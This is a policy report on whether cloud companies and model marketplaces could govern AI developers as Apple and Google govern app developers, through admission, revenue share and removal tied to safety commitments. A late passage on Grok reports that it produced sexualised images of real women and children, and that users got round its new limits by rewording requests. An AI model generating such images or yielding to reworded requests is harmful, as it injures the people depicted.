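# App-store revenue sharing as a model for tying AI compute and model access to safety commitments

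## What would it mean to run AI access like an app store?

An app store is an online shop for downloading phone or computer software. Apple runs the App Store for the iPhone, and Google runs Google Play for Android phones. Most of the apps come from outside people and companies, called app developers. The company that runs the store, the platform owner, keeps a percentage of developers' sales there as a commission, which varies with the store, the country and the size of the developer. The platform owner also decides which apps the store carries, so a developer who wants to reach iPhone owners has a strong reason to follow Apple's rules, including rules that no law requires.

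AI developers, the companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, seem to be in a somewhat similar position to app developers. Most rent their chips from a cloud company, and many also sell part of their output through one. The hypothesis is that cloud companies and other go-betweens could use their position as app stores do. An AI developer would get chips, customers or better terms for keeping its safety promises, and would lose some of these for breaking them.

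### Why sellers stay on a platform

Economists call an app store a two-sided platform: a business that brings two groups together, often buyers and sellers, and treats the two differently, for instance by charging one and letting the other in free. Software is one of the main examples in the survey by Peitz (2023), in *Governance and Regulation of Platforms*. Phone owners want a shop with many apps, and app developers want a shop with many phone owners, so each group's presence gives the other a reason to stay. Peitz writes the value of a platform to a member of one group as

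v = r + α·n(own) + β·n(other) − A

Here r is what the platform would be worth to a member with no one else on it (for its programming tools or payment handling, for example), n(own) and n(other) are the numbers of people in the member's own group and in the other group, α and β are the value of each extra person in those groups, and A is the fee. The member joins if v is at least as large as the value of the exit option, which is the best alternative to accepting the platform's terms.

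For an app developer, access to customers usually makes up most of v. A burdensome rule works like a rise in A, and the developer will accept it until v falls to the value of the exit option. A rival store with more favorable rules but few customers does little to raise that value. Platform owners can also lower the value of the exit option. Peitz's example is the price-parity clause, which forbids sellers from offering better prices elsewhere.

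Only part of this carries over to AI. A marketplace that sells many companies' models to many business customers is fully two-sided. A company that rents out chips is not clearly two-sided, because an AI developer gains little from having other AI developers in the same data centre. Any power the company has over those developers comes from something else, such as a chip shortage or a long contract.

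### Three powers that app stores combine

A platform owner can admit or reject a product, take a share of its sales, and remove it later. These powers are separate, even though app stores combine all three.

These powers have appeared separately in the history of AI marketplaces. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes Algorithmia, a Seattle company founded in 2013 that let outside programmers upload algorithms and took a fee each time a customer queried one. By 2018 the press was reporting that it had more than 60,000 programmers and 4,500 algorithms. Algorithmia was about as close to an app store for AI as anyone had come by then, and its business depended on the second power.

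Hugging Face, a site where people download models, used the third power, removal, before it had a content policy that covered the case. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model Kilcher had trained on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful internet forum. Three days later the company's chief executive proposed leaving the model up with more disclaimers and without the one-click demonstration. Staff then blocked access altogether.

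A safety condition is a safety promise that a platform owner requires for access or better terms, and the owner can attach one to any of the three powers. A marketplace could refuse to list a model until its maker has published test results. It could take a smaller share of sales from AI developers that submit to outside audits. Or it could withdraw a model whose maker hid a serious incident. The owner decides on admission before any harm occurs, when it knows least about how people will use the model. It can base removal on evidence of actual use, but removal is blunt and comes late. The share of sales is the only one of the three that the owner can adjust by degrees.

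### The AI supply chain

Between the factory that makes a chip and the person who types a question stand several kinds of company, and money passes up the line from the user:

1. A compute provider, which rents out chips and data centres for training and running AI models, pays a chip maker such as Nvidia for the hardware.
2. An AI developer pays the compute provider for time on that hardware, first to train a model and afterwards to run it.
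3. A model-access platform, the service through which customers reach models, passes the AI developer what those customers spend, less a part that it keeps (the resale share).
4. The maker of an application, for example a program that drafts contracts, pays the model-access platform for the requests that the program sends to the model.
5. The user pays the maker of the application, usually by subscription, and if the sale happens inside a phone app the app store may take its commission as well.

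A model-access platform can be a cloud company's marketplace, a hosting site such as Hugging Face, or the AI developer's own programming interface. Many downloads on Hugging Face are free, and a developer that sells access through its own interface has no one to share revenue with.

One company often fills several of these places. Google designs AI chips, rents them out, trains the Gemini models, sells access to them and to competitors' models, and runs an app store. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the rental of computing power outside China. Most major AI developers were subsidiaries or partners of these three. A company expected to enforce a safety condition on an AI developer may therefore also be that developer's cloud provider, business partner and direct competitor.

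### Two tests of leverage

A company needs more than a place in the chain to have leverage over its neighbours. A safety condition can change what a developer does only if complying and staying is worth at least as much to the developer as leaving. The platform owner must also prefer losing the developer to tolerating a breach. Otherwise threatening removal would be a bluff, and a developer that knows its value to the platform will ignore the threat.

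In a hypothetical example, an AI developer sells $100 million of model access a year through a marketplace that keeps $15 million, leaving the developer with $85 million. If the developer could make $65 million by selling elsewhere, it will accept a safety condition that costs it up to $20 million a year and leave if the condition costs more. The marketplace loses $15 million a year if it expels the developer, so it will do so only if it expects the breach to cost it more than that in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. If the developer's sales doubled, the marketplace would have $30 million a year at stake and its threat of expulsion would be less credible, even though a breach by the larger company would probably do more harm.

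An AI developer can exit by moving to another cloud, building its own data centres, or releasing its model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone with suitable hardware can then run. Sceptics worry most about the last option. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises an argument by Alexander that highly capable models with downloadable weights have made control through computing power partly obsolete, because people no longer need a handful of cloud companies to use them. The argument is stronger for running models than for training the largest ones, which still takes an enormous number of chips.

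### Safety commitments, and why promises alone disappointed

A safety commitment is a promise by an AI developer about testing, securing, limiting or reporting on its models. The most general kind is a published safety framework, which sets out the tests and precautions the company intends to adopt as its models grow more capable. At least 12 companies had one by late 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A company may also make narrower promises, such as to have staff and outsiders attack a model before release to find out what harm it can do, to report serious incidents, or to guard the model's weights against theft, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some of these promises have become legal requirements. In the EU, makers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay, according to the Institute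 for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

AI developers, though, have mostly chosen their own commitments and judged their own compliance. In 2023 the White House obtained eight promises from leading AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 signatories on them, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for the security of model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

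A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its commitment, which doesn't show that the company broke it. Companies have decent reasons to keep quiet about how they guard their weights, and some of the signatories hardly train models at all. The more damaging finding is that the commitments were designed without any way to monitor whether companies kept them.

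At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to define levels of risk they would regard as intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring its risk below those levels. They also promised to publish safety frameworks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty signatories had failed to do so.

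AI companies then began to weaken their strongest kind of safety promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's reasoning that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". By July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta beside Anthropic as companies that had weakened or voided such pledges. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its grades (no company scored above C+ overall) are the judgments of seven reviewers, but at least Anthropic's retreat is a matter of record.

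The executive's reasoning explains why people looked for leverage outside the companies. An AI developer that keeps a promise alone loses time and sales to rivals that promised nothing. A rule that a platform owner applies to everyone on its platform spreads that burden, but only among the rivals on the platform.

Legislation could do the same more thoroughly. But Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that the laws California and New York have passed on the most advanced models require disclosure and do not let regulators halt a release. The federal government has used export controls instead. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. This power is formidable, but AI developers cannot plan around it as they could around published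 conditions of access.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea comes partly from research on governing AI through computing power, or "compute". Sastry and colleagues made the fullest case for this approach. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large, power-hungry data centre, so outsiders can detect it. A chip's owner can deny others the use of it, which is much harder to do with an algorithm or a dataset. Processing power is also easy to measure, and a few firms control the crucial steps in making the chips.

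Three proposals would have compute providers help carry out rules set by the state. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require these companies to verify who their customers are, as banks must. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) widened this into a general role as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. The Just Security essay calls for governments to make access to the largest computing resources depend on a risk assessment before release. An app store, by contrast, largely sets its own rules and enforces them because it expects to profit from an orderly store.

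That second picture comes from writing on platforms as private regulators. Boudreau and Hagiu, in *Platform Rules*, drew the analogy from varied cases, including Facebook, a Tokyo property development and Harvard Business School. They found that platform owners govern who gets in and how people behave by combining prices with legal, technical and informational tools. Gorwa and Veale applied this idea to sites that host AI models, and asked how they could become a fair and proportionate point at which to apply rules.

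Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) bring the two lines of work together in a set of slides, *Cloud Infrastructure as a Regulatory Layer for AI?*. They offer the hypothesis, for debate and for rejection "if need be", that the cloud can provide a foundational layer of AI regulation by enforcing agreed standards. They suggest measures such as identity checks on customers and minimum safeguards for any model that runs on Bedrock, Amazon's service for reaching AI models. They compare this to Visa and Mastercard, whose terms in effect decide what pornography sites may show. They also see risks: the card networks pushed people towards alternatives when they cut off Russia, and a cloud company must settle whose standards to enforce before it enforces any. A later brief by Isobel Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, introduced in the SSRC's *New Policy Brief from AI Disclosures Project* (2025), leans instead towards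 open protocols that would spread power out.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to run access to compute or models like an app store, with admission, revenue share and removal all tied to safety commitments, so the comparison has to be assembled from these two literatures. The closest work is about the apps built on AI models. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025) suggests that app stores should award a badge to AI apps that meet regulatory standards, and *LLM App Store Analysis* (2024) deals with policing stores for apps built on language models. Other schemes for private regulation cover AI developers but involve no platform. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), private regulators licensed by the government compete to sell their services to AI companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*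 (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies certify AI developers that volunteer. Certified developers would receive protection, which only the state can grant, from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models.

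## How do app stores split revenue and control who gets in?

Suppose a small company makes a free hiking app for the iPhone and sells a $10 pack of maps inside it. The company needs Apple's consent several times before it can sell the maps, and Apple can remove the app afterwards.

### From account to payout

The company first enrols in Apple's developer programme. Apple checks the company's identity and charges a yearly fee, which is £79 in Britain according to *"One more thing…" and 76,000 Words*, the law firm Freeths' reading of Apple's contract. To use Apple's programming tools, the company must accept that contract, usually by ticking a box. Apple can change the terms at any time, and it suspends or ends the access of anyone who does not accept the new ones. To sell the maps, the company needs a further agreement, because the basic one covers only free apps.

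The company next signs its app with a certificate from Apple, a step called code signing, so that a phone can confirm who made the software and that nobody has altered it since. Apple won't accept an unsigned app for review, and the company can't install one even on its own test phones. Apple may revoke a certificate at its sole discretion. The contract's examples range from malware and breach of terms to any case where Apple thinks revocation "prudent or necessary".

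The company then submits the finished app, with a working login if reviewers need one. Apple scans it for malware, and its reviewers check it against Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, which cover safety, performance, business, design and law. Some rules are exact. For example, a drug-dose calculator must come from the drug's manufacturer, a hospital or another approved body. Other rules leave the decision to Apple's judgment. Apple rejects anything it considers "over the line", and it explains where the line is by quoting a Supreme Court justice's remark, "I'll know it when I see it". Freeths concludes that Apple may reject any app for any reason.

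Approval covers only the version that Apple has reviewed. Developers must submit every update for review, even bug fixes, so Apple can reject each one. Apple can also add rules for apps it has already admitted. In the contract, it promises not to apply new rules retroactively to apps already in the store, but it keeps the right to remove apps that don't comply with them. One new rule, announced in Apple's developer news, requires every app developer to declare by 12 January 2027 whether its apps let people share their location or look for a partner.

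Once the hiking app passes, Apple lists it. Apple can still move it to another category, change the search keywords the company chose, or remove it if the company stops supporting it.

When a hiker buys the maps, Apple takes the payment, helps with currency and tax, subtracts its commission and pays the company the rest. Apple never has to send a bill, and it can hold money back. In the EU, an app developer may use another payment processor, in which case the developer receives the money first. Under the terms in Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union*, the developer must report its sales to Apple within 15 days of the end of each month, and Apple uses the report to calculate what it is owed. Apple then has to trust the developer to report honestly or find a way to check.

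### How the rates came down

For more than a decade, the usual commission was 30%. Apple charged it from the App Store's opening in 2008, and Google took the same cut. In 2021, Google reduced its share to 15% of the first $1 million a developer earns each year and 15% of subscriptions, according to Engadget's *Google ends its 30 percent app store fee* (2026). Apple also charges small sellers 15%.

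Google's *Service fees* reports that 97% of developers distribute their apps on Google Play at no charge, and that 99% of the rest qualify for a rate of 15% or less. So the 30% rate fell on a small number of large sellers. A platform owner's power over all other developers lies almost wholly in admitting and removing apps.

Some of the large sellers fought back, and lawsuits by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, together with a new EU competition law, pushed both companies to charge less. Apple (2026) announced a single set of terms for the EU in August, to apply from 1 October. It dropped a fee per installation that it had charged very large app developers, and its commission now depends on how the app reaches the customer and who handles the payment:

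- 26% for a sale in an App Store app through Apple's own payment system;
- 20% if the app uses another payment processor;
- 15% if the app links to a website where the customer pays;
- 5% if the app comes from outside the App Store.

The commission for small sellers, and for subscriptions after their first year, is 15% instead of 26%, and 10% instead of 20% or 15%. The 5% rate is the same for both groups. Apple has since extended the 26% rate to Taiwan, where its standard commission was 30% until 31 October 2026.

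Google instead split its single percentage fee into two. It now charges a service fee on every sale and adds a billing fee, 5% in the first regions, only if the sale goes through Google's own payment system. Feng (2026), in *Expanded billing choice and lower fees on Google Play*, explains that app developers can offer another payment system or a web link beside Google's and avoid the billing fee on those sales.

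The service fee is 10% on subscriptions and on a developer's first $1 million a year. On other sales it is 20% for "new installs" and 25% for "existing installs". An install counts as new if the customer first installed the app from Google Play, or first updated it there, on or after the day the fees changed in that region. A developer whose app has many long-standing users will therefore keep paying the higher rate for years. Apps that meet certain quality requirements get five percentage points off either rate.

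The new fees began on 30 June 2026 in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Google's latest timetable lists Australia and Japan for 30 September 2026, South Korea for 31 December 2026, and the rest of the world for 30 September 2027. The old rates of 15% and 30% apply in each of these places until the new fees begin there.

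### What a $10 sale leaves

The table shows what the hiking company would keep from one $10 map pack, before tax, on each route.

| Route | Platform owner takes | App developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, standard rate | 30% | $7.00 |
| Apple, small-seller rate | 15% | $8.50 |
| Apple in the EU, App Store, Apple's payment system | 26% | $7.40 |
| Apple in the EU, App Store, another payment processor | 20% | $8.00, less payment costs |
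| Apple in the EU, outside the App Store | 5% | $9.50, less payment costs |
| Google, new install, Google's payment system | 20% + 5% | $7.50 |

On these numbers, a large seller in the EU has a strong reason to leave the App Store, since it would keep $9.50 per sale instead of $7.40. But it would have to handle payments, tax and customer complaints itself. If that costs 50 cents a sale, the seller keeps $9.00 and comes out ahead only if enough customers follow it out of the store to preserve more than about 82% of its sales (7.40 ÷ 9.00).

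Leaving the store is less attractive for a small seller. It already keeps $8.50 in the store, so it would need to retain 94% of its sales to break even. The lower rate saves small sellers money, but it also means they have very little to gain by leaving. Developers also have little to gain by avoiding Google's billing fee. Switching to another payment processor saves 5%, and most of that may go to the new processor.

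### Why app developers stay

Control of the device ties developers to an app store more strongly than anything else does. An iPhone installs only software that Apple's signing system accepts, and where Apple doesn't allow rival stores, a developer who wants an ordinary app on the phone has to go through the App Store. Apple's guidelines point to one alternative, a website that people open in the phone's browser. That is enough for some products, though a website can do less with the phone than an app can.

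Android has always been more open. SlideME, an independent store, came out several months before Google's own, according to *I downloaded the first third-party app store from Google Play* (Grush, 2026). Many others followed, but customers had to take extra steps to install them. RevenueCat, which sells subscription software to app developers, lists the usual steps as finding the store's website, downloading a file, changing a setting, and getting past a warning screen and a blocked install. These steps were never hard for a determined person, but most customers don't want to switch app stores enough to take them.

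It is difficult to tell how much of this was due to the nuisance and how much to habit or satisfaction with Google Play. The United States now offers a rough test, because a court has ordered Google to let customers find and install rival stores inside Google Play. By early November 2026, one store, Aptoide Games, was available this way. Grush found it easy to install but called the effort so far "fairly tepid". A few months is too short to settle the matter. The fees are also an obstacle, since a store must pay Google $5,000 to join and $5,000 a year after that.

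Payment habits work in a similar way. Apple and Google already have the customer's card details, so a purchase takes a tap, whereas a website may ask for a new account and a card number. In the EU, Apple also requires a parental gate (a step that brings in a parent or guardian) before anyone under 18 can pay by another method in an App Store app. The gate is meant to protect minors, but it adds work for the developer. Developers must also keep their choice of payment methods for 12 months, which makes it risky to try a new one.

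An app developer who sells outside Apple's systems may also have to take over work that the store did for its commission. eWeek's *Apple Simplifies EU App Store Fees, but Developers Face New Tradeoffs* lists tax, reporting, payment processing and customer support among these jobs. Google's payment system covers more than 195 markets and 300 local payment methods. A company the size of Epic can build a substitute for the markets it cares about, but the hiking company probably can't.

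### The ways out

Web purchase is the mildest exit, because the app stays in the store and only the payment moves, but it doesn't always avoid the commission. In the EU, Apple takes its 15% if the customer buys within seven days of tapping a link in the app. Apple doesn't charge this commission if the app mentions an offer without linking to it. Google also charges its service fee on sales through web links, at 20% for both new and existing installs. Web purchase has still mattered to large sellers. Engadget connects Fortnite's return to the American App Store in May 2025 partly with permission to send customers elsewhere to pay.

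Developers can make a fuller break from Apple's store by moving to another one. Apple allows other stores on the iPhone in the EU and Japan, but anyone who wants to run one needs its authorisation. Since 1 October 2026, an applicant in the EU has had to meet one of seven tests, such as a stock-market listing, venture funding, a financial audit or a $1 million letter of credit. These test whether the applicant is a solid business, so a well-funded but careless operator could pass.

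A platform owner may also collect fees on apps that customers find through a rival store. In the United States, Google lets rival stores list apps from the Google Play catalogue. According to Subscription Insider's *Google Play Will Share App Listings With Rival Stores*, a customer who finds an app this way still downloads it through Google Play, and the developer still owes Google's service fee. The arrangement gives a new store more apps to list but doesn't give their developers better terms.

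An app developer can also let customers install the app from the developer's own website, without a store. Google has long permitted this on Android, and Apple permits it in the EU for companies that pass the same kind of test as store operators.

In most countries outside the United States and Europe, Google is setting up the Registered App Stores programme, which lets other stores distribute apps outside Google Play under Google's supervision. Enrolment opened on 27 October 2026, and the programme starts on 1 December (McNeal, 2026, *Android opens enrollment for program that brings one-tap sideloading for app stores*). Customers of a registered store can install an app with one tap and get updates in the background, much as they do with Google Play. At first this works only on phones with the latest version of Android. Registration is optional, and customers can still install unregistered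 stores as before.

In return, the store must pay an annual fee of $10,000 before Google will look at its application, according to Slashdot's *Google Begins Certifying Registered App Stores For Android* (2026), which quotes the technology site Ars Technica. The store must also remove illegal content, protect intellectual property, publish privacy policies, maintain several security measures and give Google copies of all its apps. If too much of its catalogue turns out to be malware, Google charges extra for reviews.

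Here Google offers stores easier installation in return for a flat fee, rather than a percentage of sales, and a set of promises. Stores with poor records pay more. Of all the arrangements in this market, this is perhaps the closest to a safety condition that an AI marketplace might set, although the conditions apply to stores and not to app developers.

### When the commission shrinks and the gate stays

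Under its EU terms, Apple gives up most of its commission on apps sold outside the App Store but keeps some control over them. Their developers pay 5% instead of 26%, and still need an Apple account, an Apple contract and Apple's signature on the app. The app must also pass notarization, a basic review that Apple requires of every iPhone app wherever it is sold. Developers choose between full App Store review and notarization alone when they submit an app, according to Apple's *App Review*.

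In notarization, Apple uses automated checks and human review to assess whether the app does what its maker claims, works without serious bugs, avoids promoting physical harm, contains no malware, and does not take private data without the user's knowledge. Apple then encrypts and signs the app. During installation, the phone checks that the app has not been tampered with and comes from an authorised store or website. If Apple later finds known malware in an app, even one distributed outside the App Store, it can block new installations and stop the app from opening on phones that already have it.

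Notarization leaves out many of Apple's App Store rules. Apple marks the guidelines that apply to notarization, and they don't include its App Store bans on pornography and on encouraging people to smoke. But Apple has made notarization stricter in places. In the autumn of 2026, it announced that it would block apps that facilitate human trafficking or the exploitation of children from every route onto the phone.

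Apple defends the requirement by arguing that no store operator is responsible for an app distributed from a website, so a bad actor could harm people for a long time before anyone noticed. Apple's commercial interest in keeping control of the iPhone may be a reason to discount this argument a little. But the argument is still sensible, because the remaining check matters more when there are fewer intermediaries between an app's maker and the customer.

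Google has gone further in separating control over apps from commission on sales. From 30 September 2026, Android phones that ship with Google's services block normal installation of apps from unregistered developers in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. The rule covers Google Play and the stores of Samsung, Xiaomi and other phone makers, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026). F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, says phones with Google's services make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China. To register, developers must give Google government identification and pay a fee, but Google takes no share of sales for registering them. Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* compares verification to an airport identity check, which is separate from the bag search.

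F-Droid objects that whoever checks identities can also turn people away. TechRepublic's *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google's New Decree* reports that F-Droid board member Marc Prud'hommeaux called Google's registration scheme a "choke point" that threatens thousands of open-source apps. Many of these apps are free, and some of their makers may not want to give Google their names. A lower commission could not persuade these makers to register, because they pay none. If they don't register, they lose their normal route to most Android phones.

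A platform owner can thus keep control over which apps it admits after giving up most or all of its power to charge them. Charging without controlling admission is much harder. Apple can ask for 15% of a sale on someone else's website because the seller wants to keep its app on the iPhone, and Apple lists breach of contract among its grounds for revoking a certificate. Without that threat, Apple would have little power to collect the commission.

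A cloud company may therefore be able to set safety conditions for an AI developer without taking a share of its sales, but it needs to control something the developer can't easily replace, as Apple controls what an iPhone will install. It also needs to pay for the checking. Without a commission, it has to charge flat fees, use money from other parts of its business, or make the review cheaper and less thorough.

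## Has app-store control made apps safer?

Apple and Google defend their control over apps mainly on safety grounds, and each publishes yearly figures on the bad apps it has stopped. These figures are strong evidence that both companies check apps on an enormous scale, but much weaker evidence that the checks work. In 2026, outsiders found dozens of apps of one banned kind with an ordinary search.

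### What the yearly figures count

Apple and Google use software to do much of their app screening and to help human reviewers decide where to look. Apple's software searches for malicious patterns, compares new apps with existing ones and flags suspicious changes in updates, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, and checks apps again after publication. Both companies also check what data apps access. In 2025, Apple rejected more than 443,000 submissions for privacy violations, and Google stopped more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data.

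According to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, the company reviewed 9.1 million submissions, counting each resubmission separately, and rejected 23% of them. Apple cited its performance rules, which cover faults such as crashes and unfinished features, in about 1.35 million rejections, and its safety rules in only about 151,000. Developers got 387,087 submissions approved after a rejection, presumably in most cases by fixing what Apple had objected to. So Apple's power to reject apps does change them, but it affects their quality more often than their safety.

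Apple also removed 166,899 apps that were already in the store, including 90,608 for fraud and 72,271 in a clean-up of outdated apps. Developers appealed 26,305 removals and won back 423 apps, less than 2%. Apple says so few appeals succeeded because most of the removed apps were illegal or fraudulent. That may well be true, but Apple also decides the appeals.

The table compares 2025 with 2024. The 2024 figures come from AppleInsider's *Millions of apps were denied by Apple in 2024 amid fraud crackdown* and Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps*.

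| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple: submissions reviewed | 7.7 million | 9.1 million |
| Apple: submissions rejected | 1.93 million | 2.09 million |
| Apple: apps removed | 82,509 | 166,899 |
| Google: apps blocked before publication | 2.36 million | 1.75 million |
| Google: developer accounts banned | 158,000 | 80,000 |

Apple's totals rose and Google's fell, and each company treats its own as good news. Google thinks its defences are discouraging bad actors from trying, but it may instead have missed more of them. The counts fit both explanations, because nobody knows how many harmful apps got through. Blocking 1.75 million bad apps would mean Google caught 99% of them if it missed 20,000, but only half if it missed another 1.75 million. IBTimes UK's *Apple's App Store released its annual report* points out that neither company releases figures verified by an outside auditor.

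In 2025, Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary games or tools before their makers altered them to commit financial fraud. That is equal to about 2.7% of the 2.17 million apps in the store. It is a minimum for the failures, because it includes only the apps Apple found.

None of the company totals can supply a failure rate, because estimating one requires picking a sample of apps and testing them all. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown did this by hand for 155 apps from the two stores that can swap one person's face onto another's body. Of these, 109 (70%) could produce a nude image of someone who had not consented, 16 more blocked only some of the attempts, and the other 30 blocked every attempt. The rate doesn't apply to apps in general, since the researchers chose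 a type that is easy to abuse, and some of the makers may never have intended this use.

### Nudify apps in both stores

Face-swap apps overlap with a larger group called nudify apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photos of people into nude or sexualised images. Both stores ban nudify apps. Google's policy specifically prohibits apps that claim to undress people, even as a prank, and Apple's forbids overtly sexual material.

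In its January 2026 report *Broken Promises*, the Tech Transparency Project, an American advocacy group, tested whether these bans worked. Its staff searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tried dozens of the top results, along with apps from a list that the broadcaster CNBC supplied. Using only free features and AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist, they asked image and video apps to undress the woman and face-swap apps to put her face on a nude body. If an app had no free features, they judged it by the templates it advertised.

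They counted 55 offending apps in Google Play and 47 in the App Store, or 64 different apps, since 38 were in both. AppMagic, an analytics firm, estimated that these apps had been downloaded 705 million times and had earned $117 million over their lifetimes. Many of the apps have other uses, so these totals don't measure the amount of abuse. With a commission of at most 30%, the two stores together would have received no more than about $35 million.

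Both companies acted quickly once they had the list. Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps (the project counted 27), and Google removed 31. ForkLog reported that two of the apps Apple removed later returned after their makers fixed them. Apple recorded only 360 removals under its rule on sexual content in all of 2025. It may have removed similar apps under other rules, but it's still striking that a small group could find 47 by searching the store.

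In April, the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* used a stricter method. Staff opened new accounts, entered seven search terms in each store and tested the top ten results for each term. In the App Store, 18 of 46 apps could undress women or put them in scanty clothing, and in Google Play 20 of 49 could. These shares of about 40% apply only to results for searches like "deepnude", not to the rest of the store.

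The report's more damaging finding is that the stores promoted the apps. In three App Store searches, the top result was an ad, sold by Apple, for a nudify app. Google showed a row of sponsored apps, some of them openly pornographic. Apple's autocomplete suggested searches that led to nine nudify apps, and Google's led to two. Thirty-one apps had age ratings that made them available to minors. After the report, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. Google's spokesperson said the company investigates "when violations of our policies are reported to us", which leaves much of the work of finding violations to people outside the company.

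The April tests also found some improvement. DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart had produced nude images in January but now refused to, though they would still put a woman in a bikini. The project considers the bikini images a breach of Google's ban on apps that degrade or objectify people. The maker of one companion app replied that swimwear is not sexual content, and the lawyer for a face-swap app said Google had investigated the app and found it fully compliant.

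The Tech Transparency Project's October study, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), used four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy. Together, the accounts could download 135 nudify apps. Parental controls on two of the accounts reduced the number but still let through 24 apps from Apple and 51 from Google. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026), the stores rely largely on developers to decide which ages their apps suit, so an app gets past the controls if its developer answers falsely.

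The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. These totals are much higher than January's, but the searches were different, and EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that the tally included apps that could only add bikinis or lingerie. Totals this large probably reflect some very popular photo and video apps.

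Apple removed 25 of the apps during the study and Google removed six, according to 商傳媒's *科技巨頭防線失守？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the Guardian's coverage. Apple told the Guardian that it also removes developers who add such features after review. But the removed apps kept working on the test phones, so Apple evidently did not disable them remotely, which it can do with known malware.

In July, San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple remove eight nudify apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026), and Apple took down several. In October, Apple rewrote its guidelines to ban nudify features hidden inside ordinary photo editors. Sherman (2026) objects in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that the old rules already covered these apps. About two weeks after the change, Wired reported on a network of more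 than 400 apps that could make such images. Sherman campaigns on the issue and wrongly gives the $3.9 billion as Apple's and Google's revenue when it is the apps', but the criticism of the new rule seems fair, because the stores had enforced their rules too little and the new wording didn't change that.

### The demand to remove X and Grok

Most nudify apps come from little-known companies, so a store loses little by removing them. Removing X, Elon Musk's social network, would be a bigger loss. X includes Grok, a chatbot from Musk's AI company xAI, and Grok also has its own app. In early January 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and of children. The Office of Senator Ossoff's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026) cites New York Times estimates that millions of sexualised images appeared on X within days.

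On 9 January, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove both apps until Musk dealt with the problem. Women's and advocacy groups made the same demand. The senators wrote that inaction would undermine the companies' main defence of their stores, the claim made "in public and in court" that an app store is safer than direct downloads (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). They also pointed out that both companies had quickly removed lawful apps for reporting immigration raids after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security.

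Neither Apple nor Google immediately answered questions from Satter, who covered the letter for Reuters, and both apps stayed in both stores. To the public, the companies appeared to have done nothing.

Apple had been pressing xAI in private, as it described in a letter to the senators dated 30 January, which NBC News obtained in April. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple found that X and Grok both broke its guidelines and demanded a plan for moderating content. It rejected xAI's first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". After reviewing new versions, Apple decided that X had largely fixed its violations but Grok hadn't. It rejected the Grok submission, warned that it could remove the app, and approved a later version after more changes. Much less is known about Google. iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* notes that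 neither company had shared its reply to the senators, and only Apple's leaked.

During the controversy, xAI limited image editing to paying subscribers, restricted how users could edit pictures of real people and blocked image generation in some countries. NBC News found that people could still get around some of the limits by rewording their requests. But when the Tech Transparency Project tested the Grok app for its April report, the app rejected requests to undress women in uploaded photos.

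This is the best example so far of an app store making a large AI developer change a product for safety reasons, but xAI had other reasons to make the change. Regulators in Britain, the EU and California had opened investigations, and Indonesia had blocked Grok. The changes did not end the matter, and in November Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over sexualised images on Grok.

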